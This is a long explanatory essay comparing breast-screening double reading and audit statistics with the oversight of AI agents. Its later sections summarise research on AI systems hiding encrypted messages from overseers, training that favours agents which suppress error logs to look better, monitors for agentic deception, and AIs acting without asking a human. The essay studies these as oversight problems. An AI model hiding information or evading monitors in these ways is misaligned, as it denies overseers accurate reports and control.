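# What clinical double reading shows about overseeing a better-informed decision maker

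## How medicine checks a specialist's decision

In double reading, two trained readers each judge the same medical scan or tissue slide. Its best-known use is breast cancer screening. Most European programmes send every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) to two readers, and a third reader or a panel decides the cases where they disagree. England's programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026).

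Medicine has other checks of the same general kind, such as senior doctors supervising trainees and hospitals reviewing past decisions. In each, a checker (the person or system that reviews another's decision) tries to catch errors without adding new ones. Checkers differ a good deal in what they can see. Some have everything the specialist had, but others have only the specialist's notes, which may leave out a privileged observation, something the specialist saw or learned but didn't record. People who oversee AI agents have a similar difficulty, and medicine has decades of figures on how well its own checks work.

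### One mammogram, from first reader to follow-up

The English breast screening programme invites women every three years from the age of 50 up to their 71st birthday. A mammographer takes two images of each breast. Under the programme's *Breast screening pathway requirements*, two qualified readers must read every examination. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) describes the reading step in the Netherlands, where two radiologists assess the images independently within a day or two. Each radiologist gives each breast a category from a standard scale. Category 1 means no sign of cancer and category 2 means a benign finding; in either case, the woman waits for her next invitation. Category 0 (not enough information), 4 (suspicious) or 5 (highly suggestive of cancer) means the programme recalls her for further tests.

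When the two Dutch radiologists disagree, one of them looks again, and either the woman is recalled after all or a third radiologist decides. Settling a case this way is called arbitration. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) describes how some English services use a single third reader and others a panel, and how some also discuss cases that both readers flagged. It also notes that an arbitrator can reduce unnecessary recalls but cannot find additional cancers. This is because arbitrators see only the cases that at least one reader flagged, so a cancer that both readers missed never reaches them.

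Programmes also differ in whether the second reader knows what the first one decided. In blinded reading, the second reader cannot see the first decision. British reporting software lets second readers look it up, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, a retrospective study, and current European guidelines make no recommendation on blinding.

A woman in England who is recalled after screening should be offered a clinic appointment within three weeks of her screen. At the clinic she has more imaging, a clinical examination and, if the findings warrant it, a needle biopsy, which takes a small tissue sample for a pathologist to examine. Specialists from several disciplines then meet and agree on the outcome for every woman who had a biopsy. If a woman had no biopsy, a second assessor reviews her case where possible before the clinic discharges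 her.

It takes longer to learn whether the decision was right for women whom nobody recalled. Some of them develop an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. The English guidance, *Breast screening*, last updated in 2024, reports about 3 interval cancers for every 1,000 women screened, compared with about 9 cancers found by screening. For each interval cancer, at least two reviewers independently reread the old mammograms before looking at the images from the time of diagnosis. In about 80% of cases they find no visible cancer. In 13% the signs were so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and in 7% most readers would have caught the cancer.

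Seven percent of 3 in 1,000 means that two readers miss an obvious cancer in about 2 of every 10,000 women screened. That number is very small partly because a case goes into the milder category when reviewers disagree about whether the lesion was obvious. Gommers cites studies that count 14% to 35% of interval cancers as missed. Even at 35%, most interval cancers are outside the readers' control. If the image shows no cancer, a second reader of the same image can't help, and only a different test or an earlier appointment could have.

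### Counting results for 1,000 women

In 2024 the Dutch programme screened 874,391 women, recalled 20,002 and found 6,303 cancers. Gommers reports that about another 2,200 cancers a year are diagnosed within two years of a negative screen. The figures below are scaled to 1,000 women.

| | Breast cancer | No breast cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 7.2 | 15.7 | 22.9 |
| Not recalled | 2.5 | 974.6 | 977.1 |
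| Total | 9.7 | 990.3 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the process flags, here 7.2 out of 9.7, or 74%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 974.6 out of 990.3, or 98.4%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 7.2 out of 22.9, or a little under a third.

All three numbers are easy to misread. The 74% is calculated by counting every interval cancer as a miss, including those no reader could have seen, so it measures the performance of the programme rather than the skill of its radiologists. It also depends on the follow-up period for interval cancers, which is two years in the Dutch count and three in the English one. Specificity looks excellent because nearly everyone is healthy. If it fell by one percentage point, about ten more women in every 1,000 would get a false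 alarm, which is more than the number who have cancer.

A high positive predictive value can be a bad sign. NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025) reports that the programme in England referred 68,664 women for further checks in 2023–24 and found 16,677 cancers, which gives a value of about 24%. A service could raise that figure by recalling only the most obvious cases. The programme's standards, *Breast screening supporting information*, warn that a very high value may mean smaller cancers are being missed and appearing later as interval cancers.

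A reader forms some degree of suspicion about each mammogram and recalls the woman if that suspicion passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the same reader catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. A check that only makes readers more willing to recall women will therefore raise sensitivity without improving their judgment, so showing that a check works requires both its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate.

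Two further measures describe the check itself. The error-catching rate is the share of the first decision maker's errors that the check corrects. Wrongful overruling happens when a check replaces a correct decision with a wrong one. Before-and-after figures usually give only the net of the two. For example, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled three studies from the era of film X-rays and put sensitivity at 0.75 for single reading and 0.83 for double reading. A single reader at 0.75 misses 25 cancers in 100, and the second reading recovers a net 8 of them, or about a third. The true catch could be larger, if arbitration also threw out some cancers that the first reader had flagged. (The uncertainty ranges around the two sensitivities overlap heavily, so "a third" is an illustration more than a finding.)

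### How far two readers agree

Researchers often describe a pair of readers by how often they agree. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) covers 401,682 English women whose mammograms two readers had judged independently. The readers agreed on 97.2% of the 315,395 women who had attended screening before.

That sounds close to perfect, but each reader recalled fewer than 4% of these women. Two people who picked their 4% at random would also agree nearly all the time, because both would leave almost everyone alone. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that tries to subtract this chance agreement:

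$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reader recalls women. In this group $p_o$ is 0.972 and $p_e$ is about 0.928, so kappa is roughly 0.045 divided by 0.072, or 0.62. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The raw counts may be more informative. At least one reader wanted to recall 16,208 of the women, and both wanted to recall 7,488 of those, which is under half.

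Kappa tends to fall as the condition that readers are looking for gets rarer. Quinn and colleagues found that readers agreed less often about returning women who had cancer (90.2%) than about those who did not (97.4%), yet kappa was higher for the women with cancer (0.80) than for the rest (about 0.5). They conclude that kappa is the wrong measure for screening. A kappa from a mammography programme can't be compared directly with one from a clinic where half the patients are ill.

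### Single reading, audits and trainees

In the United States one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh says that mammograms there "are not routinely double read" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*). American readers recall about 10% of women, against 2.3% in the Netherlands, and Gommers attributes part of the gap to fear of lawsuits over missed cancers. The two countries also differ in how often they screen and in the type of imaging, so the whole gap can't be attributed to Dutch double reading. In the version of its guidelines printed in July 2026, the European Commission still suggested double reading, as a conditional recommendation based on moderate-certainty evidence.

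Without a second reader, more of the checking has to happen after the decision. An audit reviews a sample of past decisions, but US federal rules (eCFR) require more than a sample for mammography. Every facility must follow up all its positive mammograms and, at least once a year, calculate each physician's positive predictive value, cancer detection rate and recall rate. The rules don't require facilities to calculate sensitivity, the share of cancers that a physician detects, and a missed cancer enters the review only if the facility later learns of it.

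Supervision of trainees is deliberately even looser. Louisiana State University's rules for hospital trainees, LSU GME's *X.A. Supervision and Accountability*, allow a supervisor to watch remotely as the trainee works, be on call without watching, or review the case afterward.

### What the checker can see

These arrangements put checkers in three quite different positions.

A checker may see the same evidence as the specialist. The second reader of a mammogram has the same images as the first, including any earlier mammograms, and so can find a shadow that the first reader overlooked.

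A checker may see only what the specialist recorded, as already happens further along the screening pathway. When a cancer appears in a breast that a clinic had examined and cleared, English reviewers work from the screening images, the clinic's documentation and the stored ultrasound pictures. But the ultrasound operator searches the breast live with a hand-held probe and chooses which pictures to save. If the probe never passed over the lump, the file may show no sign that anything was missed.

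Sometimes a checker hears only the specialist's account. For example, a trainee on the ward may phone a consultant at home and report that the patient's abdomen is soft and the pain is easing. The consultant can ask good questions, but every answer comes from the person whose judgment is under review.

Mammography double reading is the first and most favourable of these three cases, and its results do not automatically apply to the other two. The two readers have similar training and see the same images. The question has a yes-or-no answer, biopsies and follow-up eventually settle many of the cases, and neither reader has an obvious reason to mislead the other. A second reader helps mainly by noticing what the first reader missed. A checker who has only the specialist's notes cannot do this, because the notes will not include anything the specialist never noticed. The limits of double reading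 probably apply more widely than its successes. If two experts looking at the same image still miss some visible cancers, a checker of similar skill who has only a description of the image should not expect to do better.

A first reader may have more skill than the checker, or more information. A consultant who checks a trainee's decision by telephone is more skilled but knows less about the patient, and more training would not let the consultant feel the patient's abdomen. A trainee who second-reads a mammogram has all the information but less skill, and more training would help.

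The English data give a rough idea of how much extra information helps when skill stays about the same. Readers have no earlier mammograms for comparison at a woman's first screen, but they usually do at later ones. An image showing the same harmless lump three years earlier can settle a question that the new image alone can't. In the study by Quinn and colleagues, largely the same pool of readers handled both kinds of appointment. First readers wanted to recall 9.6% of women at first screens and 3.9% at later ones, although the share of women in whom screening found cancer was nearly the same (0.83% and 0.89%). About one in nine of the women finally recalled from a first screen had cancer, compared with three in ten at later screens. Not all of this difference is due to the earlier mammograms, because women at their first screen are younger, and younger women tend to have denser breasts,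 which are harder to read.

Overseeing AI can be described in the same terms. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps, reads files, runs software tools or talks to a user, and then acts or recommends something. Its overseer, which may be a person or another model, sees a summary or a log. If the agent wrote the summary, the overseer is in the position of the consultant on the telephone. A log is closer to the clinic's file. It is better evidence if separate software recorded it, but it may show that the agent opened a document without showing what the document contained. Using a more capable model as the overseer narrows the gap in skill, but the overseer still lacks the information the agent had. It needs the files, the tool outputs and the conversation, or an independent way to find out what was in them.

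## What a check can catch in theory

A checker corrects an error only if three things happen. The error has to leave a trace in the evidence the checker sees, the checker has to spot the trace, and whoever has the last word has to uphold the objection. Let $t$ be the chance that an error leaves a trace, $s$ the chance that the checker spots a trace that is there, and $u$ the chance that a justified objection succeeds. The error-catching rate is then

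$$c = t \times s \times u$$

Suppose 40% of a specialist's errors leave a trace in the notes, the checker spots 60% of those, and 80% of the checker's justified objections succeed. The check then catches 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192, or about 19% of the errors, even though none of the three rates is very low on its own.

Adding checkers only raises the chance that someone spots a trace. If two people read the same notes and spot traces independently, at least one of them spots 84% of the traces, and the share of errors caught rises to 27%. With three people, it rises to 30%. Even an unlimited number of readers whose every objection succeeded could catch at most 40% of errors, because the other 60% leave no trace in the notes. Better notes would help more than extra checkers. If 80% of errors left a trace, a single checker with the same skill would catch 38%.

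The catch rate depends on which cases count as errors, and it means little unless one knows which were counted. If every interval cancer in England counts as an error of the programme, $t$ is only about 0.2, because reviewers see nothing on the old mammograms in about 80% of cases. If only cancers visible on those mammograms count, $t$ is 1 and the catch rate depends only on spotting and upholding.

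A check can also introduce errors by overturning correct decisions. If a share $e$ of the first decisions are wrong, and the check corrects a share $c$ of those but overturns a share $w$ of the correct ones, it removes a net $ec - (1-e)w$ errors per decision. For a specialist who is wrong in 50 of 1,000 decisions, the check above would correct about 10 errors. If it also overturned 1% of the 950 correct decisions, it would add 9.5 errors and cancel nearly all of that gain.

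### Misses that two readers share

If two readers of the same images each miss a share $m$ of the cancers, and their misses are independent, the pair misses a share $m^2$. With $m$ at 25%, the pair misses about 6%, and the second reader finds three-quarters of the cancers the first one missed.

Real readers tend to miss the same cancers. Write $\rho$ for the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two readers always miss the same cancers. From the definition of correlation,

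$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

Dividing by $m$ and subtracting from 1 gives the share of the first reader's misses that the second reader finds, which is $(1-m)(1-\rho)$. With $m$ at 25%, that share is 75% when $\rho$ is 0 and 37.5% when $\rho$ is 0.5. The pooled European sensitivities of 0.75 and 0.83 would fit a $\rho$ of very roughly 0.57, if arbitration threw out no cancers.

Readers' misses can be correlated even when the readers don't influence each other. Suppose 20 of 100 cancers are invisible on the image, and each reader independently misses 1 in 16 of the other 80. Each reader then misses 25 cancers. They miss just over 20 of the same cancers, so the correlation between their misses, $\rho$, is 0.75. Blinded reading stops the first decision from swaying the second reader, but it can't remove this correlation, which arises because some cancers leave no trace on the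 image.

The same arithmetic applies to panels of AI judges, meaning language models that grade other models' work. A common formula for how many independent judges a panel of $k$ is worth is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2. As $k$ grows, the formula levels off at $1/\rho$, so a panel with the second correlation could never be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges. The formula describes how much noise a panel averages away, not the share of errors it catches. The nine-judge study measured shared errors more directly and found that all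 nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

Using judges from different companies seems to be only a partial remedy for correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that share a developer or a base architecture, but also between models that are individually more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found especially strong dependence among high-accuracy frontier judges, including judges from different providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of judge, called a decision model, and still found correlated errors. Its data could not separate the possible causes, which include shared training and disagreement among the human raters who set the standard.

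Hossain and colleagues suggest first testing judges on a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes they share. Shared mistakes can make agreement between judges misleading. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared mistakes.

### When a casting vote helps

Suppose two equally accurate readers answer a yes-or-no question and disagree in a share $D$ of cases. Exactly one of them is right each time they disagree, so each is right in half of the disputes. If a third reader settles the disputes and gets a share $a$ of them right, accuracy changes, compared with using one reader alone, by

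$$D\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The casting vote helps if the third reader is right in more than half of the disputes and harms if not. This holds whether or not the first two readers' errors are correlated, because correlation changes only how often they disagree. Disputed cases are harder than average, though, so the third reader's overall accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on disputes. Someone who is right on 95% of all cases might be right on only half of the disputed ones.

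An arbitrator has to be more accurate to reduce errors when the first decision maker has seen more than the others. Suppose a specialist who examined the patient is right in 80 of 100 disputes with a checker who read only the notes. If an arbitrator reads the same notes and is right in 60 of the 100, the result is 20 more errors than if the specialist's decisions had stood. This can happen even if the arbitrator does better than chance and is as skilled as the specialist. A two-to-one vote against the specialist is weak evidence of a mistake if both opposing votes rest on the same limited notes.

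In screening, a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall also do different amounts of harm. Suppose two readers disagree about 100 women, 5 of whom have cancer. The programme could recall all 100, or it could ask a third reader to arbitrate. If the third reader clears 70 healthy women and one woman with cancer, arbitration is much more accurate than recalling everyone, but it is worth having only if a missed cancer is less than 70 times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

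### What a clean audit proves

An audit draws a sample of $n$ past decisions at random. If a share $e$ of all decisions are wrong and the auditor recognises every error, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1-e)^n$$

If 1% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. A sample of 299 raises that chance to 95%.

Often the audit finds nothing, and the question is how bad the error rate could still be. The usual answer is the rate at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance. Setting $(1-e)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-e) \approx -3$. For small $e$, $\ln(1-e)$ is close to $-e$, so the bound is

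$$e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, 300 decisions without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. After 20 such decisions, the bound is 15% (14% without the approximation), which is too high to give much reassurance about a surgeon.

Now suppose the auditor catches each error only with probability $q$. Each sampled decision then reveals an error with probability $eq$ instead of $e$, so the rule applies to $eq$ and the bound on the error rate itself becomes

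$$e \approx \frac{3}{nq}$$

If $q$ is 0.19, as in the worked example, 300 clean decisions show only that the error rate is below about 5%. Getting that bound back to 1% would take nearly 1,600 clean decisions.

An organisation can't estimate $q$ from the audit results alone, because a clean sample could mean either that the specialist made no errors or that the auditor missed them. It can estimate $q$ by planting known errors among the sampled cases, but people tend to plant errors that show up in the record, which makes the estimate too high. The formula also holds only if the sample is random and the specialist doesn't know which cases the auditor will pick.

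### When the checker's verdict trains the decision maker

These formulas apply to an AI overseer as well as to a radiologist, but their inputs may be less stable for AI. Changing a hospital's audit doesn't make tumours fainter, but an AI developer may train a model on the checker's verdicts, which can favour errors that leave no trace. A value of $t$ measured before training may be too high afterwards.

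The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote about an early version of this difficulty in 2016, under the name informed oversight. An overseer scores a learning system's actions, and training pushes the system toward actions with higher scores. Taylor (2016) gives two examples of why an overseer may score the actions inaccurately even if it is more intelligent than the system.

Plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect. For example, a system that writes novels could copy an existing novel and reword it so that a text search finds nothing. A person who compared the two books would see the copying at once, but would first have to know which book to compare it with.

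The other example is more artificial and more decisive. A system makes pictures of cats, and the overseer has to make sure that it isn't hiding messages to a third party in the last digits of the pixel values. In a picture with no message, those digits are random. Both the system and the overseer know the third party's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, but neither knows the private key needed to decrypt it. Encrypted text looks random, so even an overseer far more intelligent than the system has no effective way to tell whether a picture contains a message. For practical purposes, $t$ is zero.

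Christiano proposed having the system produce a report with each action, and training it to make the report informative even when this lowers the action's score. A system that writes novels, for example, would list the books it drew on. Taylor points out that nobody knows what form such reports should take in general. A list of books would expose plagiarism but not a hidden message, and other kinds of misconduct might need a different report.

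In a later essay, *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define an overseer that is better informed than the system it oversees. Roughly, the overseer qualifies if, for any quantity, someone who learned what both of them believed about it would adopt the overseer's estimate. The definition is relative to that person's point of view, and Christiano calls it preliminary. It mostly concerns drawing better inferences from the same data, which is closer to a gap in skill than to a privileged observation. Some practical versions let the overseer inspect the system's training data or internal workings, but Christiano thought none of them plausibly met the definition without further mechanisms.

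### Human feedback on partial observations

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes the missing information in a mathematical model of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of an AI's attempts at a task, an algorithm infers from their choices how much each outcome is worth, and training then makes the AI pursue the outcomes with high inferred value.

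In their model the AI sees the full state of its environment, while the human sees only an observation, such as a log. The human forms a belief about what really happened and judges each attempt by its average value under that belief. The better an attempt looks compared with the alternative, the more likely the human is to prefer it. The algorithm wrongly treats the human as having seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, training then selects the policy (the AI's rule for choosing actions) with the highest apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, which may not be the one with the highest true return, $J$. The two are related by

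$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

where $E^+$ is the human's average overestimate of what the AI achieved and $E^-$ is the average underestimate.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the truly best one. In deceptive inflation, the policy increases the human's overestimate and looks better as a result, whether or not there is any intention to deceive. In overjustification, the policy reduces the human's underestimate but achieves less, so the AI gives up some performance to make its work look as good as it is.

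Their main theorem is that at least one of the two must occur whenever training selects a policy that is not truly best and the truly best policy does not also have the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. This follows almost directly from the equation. The selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger, which means that its overestimate is larger, its underestimate is smaller, or both. The theorem also requires that each state always produces the same observation.

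One of their examples can be worked through by hand. An agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Success is worth another 10 points and failure costs 5. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, and a hidden failure costs one extra point because the human dislikes being kept in the dark. (Lang and colleagues let this penalty be any number $r$.)

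The human sees only the log. If the log shows that the drivers were installed but has no entry for CUDA, either the agent stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure, for a total of −5. The human's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure. At a suspicion of 0.5, the expected total given this log is −2.

Suppose the installation works half the time. An agent that tries it without hiding errors gets 11 or −4, an average of 3.5, and the human sees that average. An agent that hides errors actually gets 11 or −5, an average of 3. But the human sees its failures as −2 instead of −5, so it appears to average 4.5, and training selects it.

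| Chance of success | Policy | True return | Apparent return, suspicion 0.5 | Apparent return, suspicion 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop after drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Try, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Try, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop after drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Try, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Try, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

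A more suspicious human fixes the problem in the top half of the table, because hiding errors no longer benefits the agent above a suspicion of $5/(5+r)$, here about 0.83. In the bottom half, the installation will probably fail, and the best policy is to stop after the drivers. Training selects hiding at a suspicion of 0.5 and an open attempt at 0.9, because an agent that sensibly stops leaves the same log as one that hid a failure. By making the open attempt, the agent gives up 3.5 points to show that it has nothing to hide, which is overjustification. If the log can't separate good behaviour from bad, more suspicion only replaces one mistake with another. Lang and colleagues prove that no level of suspicion leads to the right policy when the chance of success is above zero but below one in three.

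Lang and colleagues show that telling the algorithm what the human could see and believed sometimes fixes this. But feedback depends only on each log's average value, so two reward functions that give every log the same average value produce the same choices, and no amount of data can distinguish them. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The algorithm may therefore overvalue success with error messages switched off and continue to hide them. The corrected algorithm found the best policy in three of four small simulations, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The ordinary algorithm found it in none.

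The human in this model is more consistent than real people, which makes the bad results more worrying. Other assumptions make them less worrying. The human's beliefs stay fixed while the AI's behaviour changes, whereas a real user might notice that silent logs often accompany broken installations. A perfect reasoner who knew the AI's policy exactly would give correct feedback on average. The model also leaves out anything the AI tells the human about its work, so it is more like reviewing a clinic's file than taking a trainee's telephone call.

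Two papers develop or qualify this work. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) looks for ways to use a model of the human's beliefs without writing out every belief. For cases where the human understands the observations perfectly but sees too little, it suggests training the reward model on the human's choices while showing it only what the human saw. *RLHS* (2025) addresses people's tendency to mispredict how an interaction will turn out for them later. It objects that the earlier model counts the user's benefit only until the interaction ends. In medicine, the first problem corresponds to image quality and the second to follow-up.

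### Paying a monitor to find deception

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, add a second AI to monitor the first. The first AI, the agent, does a task and earns a reward based on what an evaluator can see. The monitor then reads the full record of what the agent did and either describes a deception or reports that there was none. A verifier gives the monitor $+c$ for a correct accusation, 0 for a correct all-clear, and $-c$ for anything else. The agent loses an amount proportional to the monitor's score.

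Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier, the agent and monitor both behave honestly in every equilibrium. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies in which the monitor always gives its highest-scoring report and the agent does as well as it can against that monitor. The proof requires that an honest policy is among the truly best ones and that the expected penalty exceeds whatever the agent could gain by deceiving. The result still holds with a faulty verifier if its average score for any report is off by less than $c/2$ and the penalties are still large enough. The limit is $c/2$ because a perfect verifier scores the right report at least $c$ higher than a wrong one, and errors in the two scores can shrink this gap by at most twice the verifier's error.

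Of the three factors, the monitor's reward improves spotting and the verifier handles upholding. The third, the trace, is assumed, because the monitor and verifier both receive the complete record. Only the evaluator who sets the basic reward has a limited view. Li and colleagues also report less deception in experiments with small language models, including when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. Neither the theorem nor those results cover a monitor that lacks something the agent saw.

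### An off switch and a less-informed human

Other research examines when an AI should let a human stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it has incomplete information about them. If the human is rational and has all the robot's information, waiting is always at least as good as the other two options, because the human will stop only harmful actions.

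*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. Each player now gets a private observation. The players still share a payoff, the human is still rational, and asking the human carries no penalty. They play only once, and both know the rules. The paper looks for the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff.

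Their first example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The AI has written code in either an old or a modern style, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Old-style code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

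Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the AI always asks, a human on version 1.0 would get an average payoff of −1 from running it and refuses, while a human on version 2.0 would get an average of +2 and agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The AI and the human do better if the AI runs old-style code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human then knows that the code is modern whenever the AI asks, and the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under this policy the AI bypasses the human half the time, even though both want the same thing.

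Garber and colleagues also prove two limiting cases. The AI can always defer to the human without loss if its observation adds nothing to what the human knows, and it never needs to defer if the human's observation adds nothing to what the AI knows.

Giving the human more information can make the AI defer less, even when it raises the payoff. In a variant of the file example with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always asks when the human can see only the first digit. When the human can see the full number, the best strategy is for the AI to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking, and the payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

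Limited communication can have the same effect. In an example from the full-length version, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the AI sees one of three signals. Two are rare and high-stakes, and the third is common and low-stakes. Before acting, the AI can send the human one message from a fixed list.

- With one possible message, which conveys nothing, the AI always defers. The expected payoff is 7.5.
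- With two messages, it uses them to tell the human which of the rare signals it saw, and acts without asking when it sees the common one. The payoff is 9.75.
- With three messages, it can report exactly what it saw, and it always defers again. The payoff is 10.25.

If each rare signal has a 1% chance, the AI defers 100% of the time with one message, 2% with two, and 100% with three. The printed example has a small flaw, because with two messages the AI could also get 9.75 by always deferring and using the same message for the common signal and one of the rare ones. Reducing the two small losses under the common signal by a quarter breaks the tie in favour of deferring less, so the result stands.

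Less deference isn't harmful in itself here, because the strategies are by definition those that maximize the shared payoff. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes a worry when that payoff leaves out something people care about. They also leave open whether examples like these are common outside the paper. Another result may matter more for everyday checking. Giving the human more information can lower the payoff if the human ignores the fact that the AI chose to ask and judges the case as a typical one. An arbitrator who treats disputed mammograms as ordinary ones makes a similar mistake.

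The off-switch game is a poor model of double reading because its players never overlook anything. If two perfectly rational radiologists read the same mammogram, the second would be useless.

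## Second readers who see the same images

Radiologists sometimes overlook things that a second reader can find. The largest count of these cases comes from England. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), by a team under Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick, used a year of routine records on 805,206 women from 33 screening centres to compare what first readers alone would have decided with what two readers and arbitration did decide. Screening found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had flagged. That is about one extra cancer for every 1,300 women.

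Second readers also raised many suspicions that came to nothing. They wanted to recall 11,562 women whom the first readers had passed, and screening found cancer in about 5% of these, compared with 17% of the women whom first readers flagged. Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised the recall rate from 4.76% to 6.19%. Arbitration brought it down to 4.08%, so the programme found more cancers than first readers would have found alone and recalled about 5,400 fewer women. A lower threshold can't do both, so this is good evidence that the procedure as a whole improves judgment. (The comparison flatters it slightly, because a cancer that the first reader flagged and arbitration then dismissed doesn't count among the 7,055.)

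The Dutch evidence is less clear-cut on this point. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screens in the south of the country between 2013 and 2015. Both radiologists read blinded, and the programme recalled any woman whom either one flagged, without arbitration. First readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. Second readers added 612 recalls, which led to 82 more cancers being found and 530 more false alarms. That is about six and a half false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with just under four for each cancer the first readers found. Without arbitration, a second reading increases both cancers found and false alarms, as a lower threshold would. The study doesn't show whether one radiologist with a lower threshold would have done as well.

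*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (2016), a smaller Spanish study of 28,636 women, found 148 cancers with double reading and 137 with single reading. That 8% gain is close to the English gain of about 10% over first readers alone, but the difference in detection rates was not statistically significant. I would attribute this apparent disagreement with the other two studies to the Spanish study's smaller size.

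None of these studies had a group of women whose mammograms only one person read. The "single reading" results come from the first of two readers, who knew that a colleague would also look. Coolen and colleagues point out that radiologists might read differently without a second reader, and Yee, in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*, reports the same warning from the English team. A first reader who expects a second might take less care, which would make the second reader look more useful than they are. Or the first reader might flag doubtful cases more freely and leave them to arbitration, which would make single reading seem to produce more false alarms than it does.

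### The share of misses that the second reader finds

The gains above leave out the cancers that neither reader found. Working out the error-catching rate requires the interval cancers as well.

*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) followed up 106,093 Dutch film mammograms, taken from 2003 to 2006, for two years each. First readers found 492 cancers, a sensitivity of 63.9%, which implies that there were about 770 cancers and that they missed about 278. Second readers, after discussing disagreements with the first readers, found 37 more. This raised sensitivity to 68.6%, but the 37 were only about 13% of the cancers the first readers had missed.

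If the two readers' misses had been independent, a second reader of the same skill would have found 64% of those 278 cancers, or about 178, and the pair's sensitivity would have been 87%. The actual figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between their misses.

Second readers appear to do better in later cohorts. In the study by Coolen and colleagues, they caught 82 cancers that the first readers had missed. Another 162 appeared as interval cancers within two years, and a separate review of radiographers' suspicions found 6 more that both radiologists had passed. The second readers therefore caught 33% of the 250 cancers that the first readers missed. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) gives three-year results for 1,119,191 women in England, where only some of the second readers could see the first reader's decision.

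| Cohort | First reader found | First reader missed | Second reader caught | Share of misses caught | Share if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duijm and colleagues | 492 | about 278 | 37 | 13% | 64% |
| Coolen and colleagues | 616 | 250 | 82 | 33% | 71% |
| Cooper and colleagues, blinded | 3,066 | 1,057 | 289 | 27% | 74% |
| Cooper and colleagues, not blinded | 5,717 | 2,020 | 584 | 29% | 74% |

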